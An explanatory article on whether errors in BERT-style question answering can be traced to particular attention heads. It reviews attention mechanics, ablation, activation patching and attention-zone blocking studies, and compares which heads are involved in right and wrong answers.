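# Can errors in transformer question answering be traced to particular attention heads?

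## How does BERT answer a question, and what would it mean to blame attention heads for an error?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and revises those vectors layer by layer. The parts of each layer that move information between words are called attention heads. BERT, a transformer that a Google team published in 2018, has 144 heads in its base version and 384 in its large version. With some extra training, it can answer questions about a passage of text, and it gets most of them right. When it gets one wrong, the cause may be that a particular group of heads linked the wrong words, such as the "who" of the question and an unrelated name. If so, someone might be able to fix the error by changing those heads. Judging whether this is so requires knowing how a head can affect an answer and what evidence would show that it was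 responsible for an error.

### From a passage to an answer

In extractive question answering, a model is given a question and a passage, and answers by marking the start and end of a span in the passage. Suppose the passage is "Anna repaired the clock that Peter had broken." and the question is "Who repaired the clock?" The right answer is "Anna". "Peter" is a plausible wrong answer because he is also a person, his name is slightly closer to "clock", and he did something to the same clock. Answering correctly takes a few semantic dependencies, which are relations in which the meaning of one word depends on another. Here, "repaired" goes with "Anna", and "broken" goes with "Peter". A link inside the model between "who" and "Peter" would be a wrong dependency.

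BERT takes the question and passage as a single sequence, made up of an opening marker, the question, a separator, the passage and a second separator (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The example comes to 17 tokens, which are the words, word fragments, punctuation marks and markers that the model processes. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. In BERT-base, this sum has 768 components.

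Twelve layers then update the 17 vectors. In each layer, the attention heads first move information between tokens, and then an MLP processes each token separately. So only attention can bring information about the question to the word "Anna". BERT is an encoder model, so every token can attend to every other token, while tokens in a decoder model such as GPT can attend only backwards. Devlin and colleagues measured the effect of that restriction on SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 crowd-sourced questions on Wikipedia passages. When they trained the same architecture left to right, its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 87.9 to 77.8.

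The extra training on question answering, called fine-tuning, introduces two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If Tᵢ is the final vector of token i, the score of the span from token i to token j is

score(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j ≥ i,

and the highest-scoring span is the answer. Suppose "Anna" has a start score of 4.0 and an end score of 3.5, while "Peter" has 3.0 for both. The span "Anna" then totals 7.5 and the span "Peter" 6.0. (The long span from "Anna" through "Peter" is also a candidate, with 7.0.) The gap between the two names is 1.5, and for BERT to answer "Peter" something has to push that gap below zero. It is a more informative quantity than the answer alone, because a head can move it a long way without changing which name wins.

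A later version of the dataset, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage does not answer. To handle these, BERT scores a "no answer" span at the opening marker and returns a real span only if its score is higher by more than a set threshold. A model can therefore also err by giving no answer when the passage contains one.

Fine-tuning BERT for question answering adds only the start and end vectors as new parameters, but it also adjusts all the existing ones, so a finding about heads in the pre-trained model may not hold for the fine-tuned model. BERT-base matched a reference answer exactly on 80.8% of the SQuAD development questions, with an F1 of 88.5, which leaves plenty of errors to study. The difference between these figures suggests that a fair number of the misses are spans with a word too many or too few, and a wrong dependency is unlikely to explain that kind of mistake.

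### Inside one head

The formula for attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how strongly each token draws on each other token. The values hold what passes between them. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

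Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where dₖ is the length of a key, 64 in BERT-base. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for one token add up to 1.

As a simplified example, a head at the token "who" can attend to only three other tokens, "Anna", "Peter" and "clock", whose scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head draws mostly on "Anna". If the scores of the two names were swapped, "Peter" would get the 0.67, and a diagram of the head would show the wrong dependency that the hypothesis predicts.

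A head's output also depends on the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. If each value were a single number, say 1 for "Anna", 5 for "Peter" and 1 for "clock", the weighted values would be about 0.67, 1.2 and 0.09. "Peter" would then supply about three fifths of the head's output, although "Anna" receives far more attention. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason not to rely on attention weights alone, because the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

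Another matrix, the output projection, turns the head's short result into a full-length vector, which the layer adds to the token's existing vector. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step as a single multiplication applied to the results of all heads side by side. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding each head's result separately, so it is meaningful to speak of one head's contribution. The paper calls the running sum for each token, to which every head and every MLP layer adds, the residual stream. It also showed that where a head draws information from can be separated from what it moves. A head could therefore contribute to the answer "Peter" by attending to the wrong word, or by attending to the right word and passing on something unhelpful.

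A plain sum describes BERT less exactly than it describes the simplified decoder models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, which omit layer normalisation. BERT follows the original transformer design, which normalises the vector after every addition. Each normalisation rescales everything that earlier heads have contributed, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Analysts can treat that factor as fixed at its value in a given run, but the resulting sum describes only that run.

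A head's output must also reach the tokens that determine the answer. BERT computes its start and end scores from passage tokens, so what a last-layer head adds at "who" cannot affect which name BERT chooses. The head in the worked example matters only if it is in an earlier layer and a later head carries its result from "who" to "Anna" or "Peter". The effect of many heads on an answer therefore depends on other heads, which is one reason to expect that if heads are responsible for errors at all, they are responsible as groups.

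With 17 tokens, each head produces 289 attention weights, so the 144 heads of BERT-base produce 41,616 for this one short question. Switching off the heads one at a time takes 144 runs per question, while switching them off in pairs takes 10,296 and in groups of five about 481 million. BERT-large has 73,536 pairs. Researchers can't test every group, so they have to pick candidates using a measure that takes less computation and test those.

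### Four ways to link a head to an answer

The simplest measure is to read the attention weights. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this in *What Does BERT Look At?* for all 144 heads of pre-trained BERT-base, on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Some heads followed recognisable grammatical relations, but in layers 6 to 10 over half of the attention fell on the separator tokens. An even spread would have given each separator position less than 1%. Clark and colleagues then computed how much the model's loss on its word-prediction task would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the loss was barely sensitive to attention on separators, so a large weight can evidently have almost no effect. They suggested that a head attends to the separator as a way of doing nothing when its usual function does not apply. A weight near zero is more informative. If a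 head gives "Peter" a weight near zero at some token, it moved almost nothing there from the position of "Peter", though earlier layers may already have copied information about Peter to other positions.

Attribution calculates how much each component contributed to an output. One version uses gradients to estimate how much the gap between the scores for "Anna" and "Peter" would change if a head's output changed slightly. Another version, common for decoder models, multiplies a head's output vector by the vector that the model uses to score a particular next word. In BERT, the vectors S and E would replace that next-word vector. If a head adds 0.3 to the start score of "Anna" and 1.1 to that of "Peter", it has directly moved the gap by 0.8 in favour of the wrong name. Both versions produce a figure for every head in one or two passes through the model, so attribution is a practical way to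 choose candidate heads.

Calculating a head's effect from an unchanged run only estimates what would happen if the head were changed. A gradient holds for small changes and can be close to zero where a large change would matter. The direct calculation misses the effects a head has through later layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that the contributions to the final vector add up, but altering one of them changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly. Subtracting a head's contribution of 0.8 therefore does not predict the gap the model would produce without that head.

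In an ablation experiment, the experimenter sets a head's output to zero, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the model as usual. If BERT wrongly answered "Peter" before the ablation and answers "Anna" after it, the head was necessary for that error, at least with everything else in place. Setting the output to zero can produce a vector unlike any the later layers have received before, so the answer may change because the model has been damaged in some general way. Using an average reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

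If ablating a head changes nothing, that is also only weak evidence that the head was doing nothing. In their review of such experiments, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. Other components can also make up for a head that has been switched off, which is called self-repair.

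In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run of the same model. Suppose BERT correctly answers "Anna" to "Who fixed the clock?" but answers "Peter" to "Who repaired the clock?" The two inputs have the same length and differ in one word. The experimenter copies one head's output from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. If the answer becomes "Anna", that head's output was enough to restore the right answer in the faulty run. Copying in the other direction tests whether the right answer depended on the head. Ferrando and colleagues call the first denoising and the second noising. Because the model produced the copied vector itself, the intervention tends to be less artificial than replacing the output with zeros, and the result concerns a specific difference between two inputs.

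The main limitation of patching is also its dependence on a pair of inputs, because it can detect only what differs between the runs. If a head pushes towards "Peter" equally strongly in both, copying its output changes nothing, however much it contributes to the error. The method also needs carefully matched questions, and natural errors do not come with a near-identical question that the model gets right. The technique was developed mostly on decoder models. Ferrando and colleagues, whose primer covers decoders, say that most of its insights remain relevant for encoders, and patching does not require a model that writes text. Even so, the four methods may not single out the same heads.

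### Active in errors, cause of an error, cause of errors

It is easy to slide between three claims about heads and mistakes, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that a head is active during errors. Attention weights or attribution scores can support it if they are measured on both wrong and right answers. Suppose that a head ties "who" strongly to the wrong name in 150 of 200 wrong answers and in 600 of 800 right ones. The rate is 75% in both groups, so the pattern doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Even a real difference in rates would only be a correlation. The head might respond to hard passages, such as those with two people in them, which would produce more errors whatever the head did.

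To claim that a head caused a particular error, a researcher has to intervene on that head in the same run. Ablating or patching it should change the answer from "Peter" to "Anna". A change to "the clock" would suggest that the intervention damaged the model more generally. The researcher also needs to report how much the gap between "Peter" and "Anna" changed. If "Peter" had won by only 0.1, a small change to almost any head could reverse the outcome, and a dozen heads might each count as "the" cause. Applying the same intervention to other heads in the same layer guards against this. If all these checks succeed, the finding is causal, but only for that one question.

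Most people are interested in whether a group of heads causes errors in general. To test this, the researcher has to select the group on one set of errors and test it on a separate set, preferably with different wording and different kinds of question. The heads need to be tested together, because of redundancy and self-repair, and compared with random groups of the same size. The test must also include questions the model already gets right. Out of 1,000 SQuAD questions, BERT-base would answer about 808 with an exact match and miss about 192. If removing a group fixed a quarter of the misses, the model would gain 48 answers, but if it also spoiled 6% of the right answers, the model would lose about 48 and be no better off. Those heads would contribute to right answers about as much as to errors, so it would be odd to call them the source of BERT's errors.

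In *A Lens into Interpretable Transformer Mistakes via Semantic Dependency*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied models of the BERT, GPT and LLaMA families and concluded that mistakes often stem from specific tokens that carry incorrect semantic dependencies. This partly supports the idea that wrong links between words lead to wrong answers. But they also found that the same parameters can encode correct dependencies in one context and incorrect ones in another, which made it difficult to fix mistakes by adjusting parameters directly. A head is a set of parameters, so if this finding applies to heads, the head that wrongly links "who" to "Peter" in this passage may well find the right name in the next.

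## Which links between question and passage does a right answer depend on?

Each head produces 289 attention weights for the question about Anna and Peter. Of these, 25 are from question words to question words, 45 from question words to passage words, 45 from passage words to question words, and 81 from passage words to passage words. The other 93 involve a marker. Blocking one of these groups in every head at once and measuring how far the score falls takes far fewer runs than testing heads one at a time, and it narrows down where a damaging link could be.

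### Blocking attention zone by zone

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, ran this test on SQuAD and on CMRC 2018, a set of about 10,000 questions on Chinese Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned a BERT-base model for each language and averaged the scores over five random seeds. They called the four regions attention zones, and each zone's name begins with the tokens that attend. In the passage-to-question zone, passage tokens attend to question tokens, so information moves from the question into the passage.

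To block a zone, they replaced its attention scores with −10,000 before the softmax, which leaves weights of practically zero. In one experiment they kept the zone blocked throughout fine-tuning, so the model could learn to do without it. In another they fine-tuned normally and blocked the zone only at test time. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Zone blocked | SQuAD, blocked from fine-tuning on | SQuAD, blocked only at test | CMRC 2018, blocked from fine-tuning on | CMRC 2018, blocked only at test |
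|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Question to question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 27.1 |
| Question to passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| Passage to question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Passage to passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 28.6 |

The two zones in which passage tokens attend to other tokens matter most. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which is applied separately to each token's row of weights. A passage has many more tokens than a question, so blocking passage-to-question attention cuts hundreds of tokens off from the question, while blocking question-to-passage attention affects perhaps a dozen.

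Another, more direct reason is that BERT scores passage tokens as possible answers. If those tokens can't attend to the question in any layer, the vectors for "Anna" and "Peter" will be much the same whatever the question was, apart from any information that reaches them through the markers. The retrained model still gets 12.8% right, which is probably close to what guessing a likely answer from the passage would achieve.

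Passage-to-passage attention has a different job. Without it, the token "Anna" can read the question and find that it asks for a person, but it can't easily learn that Anna did the repairing. "Peter" fits the question equally well. (On CMRC 2018 the model did worse when it had trained without this zone than when it lost it suddenly, which is hard to explain.)

In the two SQuAD columns, blocking question-to-question attention halves the score of a finished model, but a model trained without it loses only about four points. The finished model evidently uses these links, although the task doesn't require them. So ablating one trained model doesn't necessarily show which links a right answer needs.

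A diagram in which "who" attends strongly to "Peter" shows a weight from the question-to-passage zone. Removing that entire zone at test time lowered scores by 3.2 points on SQuAD and 7.4 on CMRC 2018, less than removing any other zone. A harmful link is therefore more likely to run from passage to question, with "Peter" attending to "who" or "repaired", or to lie within the passage, with "Peter" attending to the wrong verb. But these drops are net changes, so removing the question-to-passage zone may have fixed some errors while causing slightly more.

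Cui and colleagues also blocked only the ten largest weights in a zone. Doing this in the passage-to-question zone cut the SQuAD score to 45.8%, while doing it in the much larger passage-to-passage zone left the score at 78.4%. When they blocked the largest weight, then the second largest and so on down to the tenth, the weight's rank correlated with the resulting score at 0.77 for passage-to-question attention on SQuAD, but only 0.16 for question-to-passage attention. The size of a weight therefore indicates its importance fairly well in passage-to-question attention but poorly in question-to-passage attention.

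Blocking zones one layer at a time gave the same broad pattern. Passage-to-passage attention mattered from the first layer. Blocking the last layer barely hurt performance, so by then the passage tokens apparently already held the information needed to answer. "Why" questions depended more than others on attention within the question and within the passage, although SQuAD's development set has only 158 of them. ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, also depended most on the two passage zones. In ALBERT, which reuses one set of parameters in every layer, the effect was spread more evenly. The large versions of all three models lost less performance than the base versions, perhaps because they have more alternative paths for the same information.

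When Cui and colleagues examined individual heads instead of layers, they found no consistent pattern across the two datasets beyond the general dependence on the passage zones. This is weaker evidence against stable heads than it may seem, because the English and Chinese models were pre-trained separately. There was no reason for the fifth head of one to correspond to the fifth head of the other.

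### What a wrong answer looks like from layer to layer

In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues examined the token vectors that leave each layer rather than attention weights. They fine-tuned BERT models on SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from different places) and bAbI (a set of artificial reasoning puzzles). For randomly chosen right and wrong answers, they projected the vectors onto two dimensions and looked at which tokens lay close together.

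One SQuAD question asks for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer is "detention". In the early layers, words about schools formed one cluster and country names another, much as they would in a simple map of word meanings. In the middle layers, "detention" moved close to "schools" and to the countries that practise it. Later, the question tokens moved next to the sentence containing the answer, and in the last layers "detention" separated from everything else. Van Aken and colleagues saw these four phases on all three datasets.

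Wrong answers looked different depending on the model's confidence. When the model was reasonably confident in a wrong answer, it went through the same phases but centred on that answer. In one example, van Aken and colleagues attribute BERT's wrong answer, "lectures", to its matching the question to the wrong sentence in the early layers. When confidence was low, the phases did not appear. Most tokens stayed in a single cluster, and sometimes the topical grouping of the early layers lasted almost to the final layer.

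The "lectures" case is close to what the wrong-dependency hypothesis predicts, but it locates the error only by layer. Each vector sums the outputs of many heads and MLPs, so a plot of the vectors can show that "lectures" has moved next to the question, but not which head moved it. Van Aken and colleagues also did not intervene on the vectors or count how many errors followed each pattern. In the terms of the previous section, they showed what is active during some errors.

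They also trained small classifiers, or probes, to read linguistic information from each layer's vectors, such as whether two expressions refer to the same person. Fine-tuning barely changed the results, so they concluded that it had little effect on BERT's core language abilities. *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021) showed that such probes can miss a large change in a model. Fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD with random noun phrases as the answers reduced its F1 on real questions to 7.4, compared with 81.9 after normal fine-tuning. Yet the probe for shared reference scored 78.9 on the model trained on random answers and 81.2 on the normal one. The probes were relying on biases in the test data, and once Ray Choudhury and colleagues corrected for these, the fine-tuned models did better than the original BERT. This casts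 doubt on the claim that fine-tuning changes little, but not on the pictures of clusters, which don't depend on the probes.

The timing of the phases is also uncertain. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used integrated gradients, an attribution method that scales a word's vector up from zero in small steps, averages the gradient of the answer's probability along the way, and multiplies that average by the vector. On SQuAD, words that also occur in the question made up 23% of the five most important passage words in the first layer and 12% in the last. Ramnath and colleagues inferred that the question and passage interact early, whereas van Aken and colleagues saw the question and evidence come together late. Both could be right, since a word can matter to the answer well before its vector moves close to the question.

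Ramnath and colleagues' result on numerical questions fits the hypothesis less well. In a "how many" question, the other numbers in the passage are the obvious wrong candidates, as "Peter" is for "who". The share of the passage's numbers that were important by attribution score rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last, yet BERT matched the reference answer on 87% of these questions. A strong late signal on a wrong candidate is therefore common even when the answer is right, so it isn't enough to identify an error.

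### Right answers after the evidence has gone

In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) changed passages to test whether a right answer comes from a proper link between the question and the sentence that supports it. They used base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with longer pre-training) and XLNet, a related transformer. The questions came from HotpotQA and from CoQA, a set of conversations about short stories. In both datasets, annotators had already marked the text that supports each answer.

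In the deletion test, Chaturvedi and colleagues removed the sentences containing that text. For CoQA they first cut off everything after the supporting sentence, in case the story repeated the information later. The right response was now "unknown". Because these models mostly answer by marking a span, the researchers had to put the answer itself back at the end of the passage whenever the deletion had removed it. A story about Alan, who goes to a nearby park after work, became "Alan works in an office. park." In a further version, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an unrelated sentence that contained the answer. The percentages of exact matches with the original answer were:

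| Model | CoQA, evidence present | CoQA, evidence deleted | CoQA, answer in an unrelated sentence | HotpotQA, evidence present | HotpotQA, evidence deleted | HotpotQA, answer in an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 44.3 | 56.7 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 59.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 15.7 |
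| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

On about half of the CoQA questions, the models still gave an answer that the story no longer supported. RoBERTa even improved on HotpotQA, which shows how easy a bare answer at the end of a passage is to spot. The middle columns therefore overstate the problem for RoBERTa. BERT's scores depended less on how the answer was put back. When the unrelated sentence replaced the bare answer, BERT's scores on CoQA fell by 3.9 points for the base model and 11.5 for the large one, while both models' scores on HotpotQA rose slightly.

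In one example, the deleted sentence said that a puppy called Rudy and his friend Thomas had been friends for almost a year. Its replacement was about someone who hadn't seen their family "in almost a year due to the pandemic". When asked how long Rudy and Thomas had been friends, XLNet-large answered "almost a year". Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that the models rely on superficial cues, such as a colour word near the object when a question asks for its colour.

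The models also had little reason to learn to decline, since only 1.3% of CoQA's training questions have "unknown" as the answer and HotpotQA has none. When Chaturvedi and colleagues added passages without evidence to the training data, with "unknown" as the target, RoBERTa-large's exact matches on CoQA after deletion fell from 55.7% to 5.0%, while its score on the original stories dropped by less than one point. BERT-base learned to decline when the bare answer stood at the end, but it still gave the old answer in 36% of cases when an unrelated sentence contained it.

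The negation test avoids this difficulty because the edited passage still has an answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the supporting text for 275 yes/no questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA so that the right answer flipped, which usually took more than inserting "not". In one story, "Mr. Earl was wifeless" became "Mr. Earl was married", and BERT-large still said that he wasn't married. On CoQA, BERT-base answered 78.2% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right for only 41.5%, so it failed to follow the edit on nearly half of the questions it had first got right. RoBERTa-large, the best of the six models, had a failure rate of 29%. On HotpotQA, the failure rates were 87% for BERT-base and 42% for RoBERTa-large. The extra training on deleted passages made no significant difference on this test.

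A smaller experiment directly tested which words the models connect. The models read that a blue car stood in front of a red house, then had to answer whether the car was red. BERT-base answered "no" to all 520 questions of this type, so it was right half the time without connecting any words. BERT-large scored 95%, but its accuracy fell to 77% when "Was the car red?" was changed to "Was there a red car?"

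These results mean that BERT could answer "Anna" either because it connected her with the repairing or because she is the first person in the passage, and the score would be the same. An error may then come from a shortcut that usually works but picked the wrong name this time, without any unusual link. The zone study doesn't settle whether BERT used the connection or a shortcut. A shortcut based on the type of answer also requires passage tokens to get the word "who" from the question, so it too would fail without passage-to-question attention. If a researcher compares heads in right and wrong answers, some of the right answers will have come from shortcuts.

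### Blocking links in newer models

Recent work supports the importance of direction, though on other tasks. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoder models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was about their score with no passage. In a decoder, answer options that come before the passage can't attend to it. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy dropped to 42.5%. Copying the options' vectors from the passage-first order into the passage-last order raised accuracy in the latter by six points. As in BERT, it matters most that the tokens representing possible answers can attend to the rest of the input. Encoders of the BERT family showed almost no difference between the two orders, as expected, although a model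 answering near chance would show none either.

Decoders may rely heavily on a few attention heads to extract answers from a passage. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that a small set of attention layers and heads is enough to produce these answers, and that one head in the model Vicuna attends sharply to the span containing the answer.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) got a different result with Laya, an encoder built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Laya chooses between options that each have a short name and a description, and it reads each option's score at a marker in front of it. A version they had fine-tuned scored 86.4% on the original questions. Deleting every description lowered this by only 2.6 points, so here too a model could do well without the text that was meant to decide the answer. When they moved each name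 onto another option's description, the model wrongly followed the name in 66.9% of a sample of 320 questions.

Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name, in layers 14 to 17 of 28, cut these errors to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%. Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions increased the errors, and blocking their attention to the question in the same layers had no effect. Khan and colleagues also blocked the markers' attention to the text in every layer and found, surprisingly, that the markers didn't need it. Information about the text presumably reached the markers through other tokens, or in the two extra layers that follow the encoder.

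This is a causal result about a specific kind of wrong link, and it held for two groups of questions not used to choose the layers. But it comes from synthetic questions and one architecture, and the link was not confined to a few heads. Switching off the most influential of the 448 heads reduced the error rate by at most 8.8 points. On the two held-out groups, removing the ten most influential heads lowered the error rate from 75.0% to 66.9%, while blocking the marker-to-name links lowered it to 19.4%. Removing 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy on the original questions fell to 41.9% because those heads also had other functions. Attention weights were a reasonable guide to which layers mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across overlapping groups of four layers. Across heads the correlation was 0.01, so a head that attended strongly to the name was no more likely than any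 other to affect the answer.

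## Do right and wrong answers run through different heads?

Removing 80 heads prevented many of Laya's errors but also spoiled many of its right answers, so its right and wrong answers must have relied on many of the same heads. The kind of repair that could work depends on how far this overlap holds in general.

When BERT answers "Peter" instead of "Anna", the error may come from heads that contribute little to right answers. Removing them would then fix the error with little effect on other answers. Alternatively, the heads that usually find the right name may have worked as usual but picked the wrong one because of the passage's wording. Removing those heads would spoil other answers. The usual heads may also have favoured "Anna", but too weakly to outweigh everything that favoured "Peter", in which case they would need to be strengthened. There is some evidence for each explanation.

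### Changing a word to see which tokens depend on it

Dong and colleagues studied semantic dependencies by changing the meaning of the input and analysing how the model's token values shifted. If changing "broken" alters the final vector of "Peter", that vector must contain information that depends on "broken".

In its simplest form, a measure of this kind compares two runs. Let x be the original input and x′ the same input with word i replaced. The dependency of token j on word i is then

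d(i → j) = ‖Tⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(x′)‖,

where Tⱼ is the final vector of token j, the one that BERT multiplies by S and E to score possible answers. Replacing "broken" with "bought" should move the vector for "Peter" a good deal, because Peter has now done something else, and the vector for "Anna" much less. If "Anna" moved further than "Peter", the model would seem to have tied the breaking to the wrong person.

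The example has 14 tokens apart from the markers, so 14 extra runs fill a table of 196 dependencies, which is far easier to read than 41,616 attention weights. The table also avoids the main problem with attention weights, because a shift in the final vector reflects everything the model did with the changed word, including the values the heads moved and the MLPs' computations. For the same reason, the table can't show which heads caused the shift.

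A large shift also leaves open whether the word counted for or against an answer. Suppose the question changes from "Who repaired the clock?" to "Who broke the clock?" The vector for "Peter" should shift a lot in a model that correctly links Peter to the breaking, because "repaired" counted against him and "broke" counts in his favour. It would also shift in a model that had wrongly linked him to the repairing. The dot product of the shift and the start vector S gives the change in Peter's start score, which distinguishes the two cases. If the score falls when "repaired" becomes "broke", then "repaired" had counted in his favour.

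*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) also combines small changes to tokens with measurements of how the vectors move. Its results support the common assumption that a model's first layers can be used in place of the whole model to explain an output. This may not hold for wrong dependencies, because a link that takes two heads in sequence, such as one from "who" to "repaired" to "Anna", can't be complete after the first layer.

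Dong and colleagues found that most tokens mainly keep their original meaning as they pass through the layers. This matters for extractive question answering because BERT picks its answer by scoring positions in the text. A high score at the position of "Peter" would be hard to interpret if the final vector there mostly represented another word. Since it still mostly represents Peter, it makes sense to ask what other information about him the model has added to it.

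They also found that the models can encode truthful dependencies in the final layer, and their summary for general readers says the models do this well. They conclude that mistakes often stem from specific tokens. In the example, the model might represent "the clock", "broken" and "Anna" properly and go wrong only at "Peter". This explanation is more specific than the hypothesis that the model misunderstood the passage, and it fits the "lectures" error that van Aken and colleagues saw in BERT, where the wrong answer had moved next to the question.

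But tracing an error to the token "Peter" does not trace it to a particular head, because all the heads in a layer add to the vector there. The wrong information could have come from a head that is active only in errors or from one that usually helps, or some head may have failed to add a correction.

### One head, two passages

Dong and colleagues say such mistakes are hard to correct because the same parameters can encode both correct and incorrect dependencies. In one sense this is trivial, because BERT runs all 144 heads on every input, so every answer, right or wrong, uses the same parameters. The substantial claim is that a setting that produces a correct link in one passage produces a wrong link in another, so changing it to suit one will damage the other.

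A very simple head can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a head links each person's name to the next main verb after it. In "Anna repaired the clock that Peter had broken", the head correctly links "Anna" to "repaired" and "Peter" to "broken". In "Anna, who had visited Peter, repaired the clock", the next main verb after "Peter" is "repaired", so the head links Peter to the repairing, even though Anna did it. The head does the same thing with "Peter" in both passages, linking it to the verb two tokens later.

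This follows because training fixes the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, so only the token vectors vary from passage to passage. If those matrices encode a rule like "match a name with the next main verb", the head will apply it to every name. The rule works for most English sentences, which is why training might produce it, but it fails when a clause comes between the subject and its verb.

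Someone who had seen only the second passage might decide to remove the head, which could fix that answer but spoil the answer to the first passage. In the first passage, the span "Anna" scored 7.5 and "Peter" 6.0. Suppose the head had lowered Peter's start score by 3.0, by marking him as the person who did the breaking. Without the head, "Peter" would score 9.0 and BERT would answer incorrectly. In the second passage, suppose "Peter" scores 8.0 and "Anna" 6.0, and the head had raised Peter's start score by 3.0. Without it, "Peter" would score 5.0 and BERT would correctly answer "Anna".

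With these numbers, weakening the head doesn't help. The first passage needs more than half of the head's output to keep "Peter" below "Anna", but in the second, less than a third can remain. With other numbers, there might be a compromise that further training could find, but it would have to work for every kind of sentence in which the head has an effect, possibly thousands of them.

Campregher et al. (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, give a real example of a head function that can help or harm. They studied the competition in decoder models between a learned fact and a contradictory statement in the prompt. Some heads promote the factual answer, and they concluded that these heads suppress copying in general rather than detect false statements. Strengthening the heads can therefore also inhibit a correct fact. A similar head would be a poor target for repair in extractive question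 answering, where "Anna" and "Peter" are both in the passage and the right answer is always a copy.

If the same parameters produce both right and wrong dependencies in this way, a repair has to depend on the input, switching the head off for the second passage and leaving it alone for the first. Listing the most influential heads for right answers and for wrong ones, then counting how many appear on both lists, should also show the sharing directly.

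### Heads that write the answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, compared the heads behind right and wrong answers in decoder models that solve problems by writing out their intermediate steps. They wanted to know why accuracy falls when a problem has more steps, even though each step needs the same skill. Their seven tasks included multiplying long numbers, counting objects and a parity puzzle in ordinary language with 10 to 50 actions. On each task, most errors were of one or two kinds. In the 50-action parity puzzle, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name.

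A decoder writes one token at a time, so Li and colleagues could find the first wrong token in a solution. They then collected cases where the model got that kind of token right and cases where it didn't. Unless otherwise noted, the results below are for the parity puzzle and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 784 heads.

They first looked for answer-writing heads, which add information about the answer directly to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Let h be that vector just after a layer's attention heads have added to it, and let a be the contribution of one of those heads. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix and applying the softmax gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If p(h) is the probability this gives to the token that the model went on to predict, the head's score is

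(p(h) − p(h − a)) / p(h).

The score is the proportional drop in probability when a head's contribution is removed, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.02 scores 0.8, as does a fall from 0.0010 to 0.0002. The measure can therefore pick out heads in layers where the prediction is still very uncertain. A few heads averaged about 0.8, most of them in layers 20 to 26 of 28, where the predicted token and the right token both rose from below 10,000th place in the model's ranking to the top ten.

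Six of the ten highest-scoring heads for right predictions were also in the top ten for wrong ones. The top-20 lists overlapped at the same rate, sharing about 12 heads. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 784 heads would share 10 × 10 / 784, or about 0.13, heads on average, and the chance of sharing six or more is about one in seven billion.

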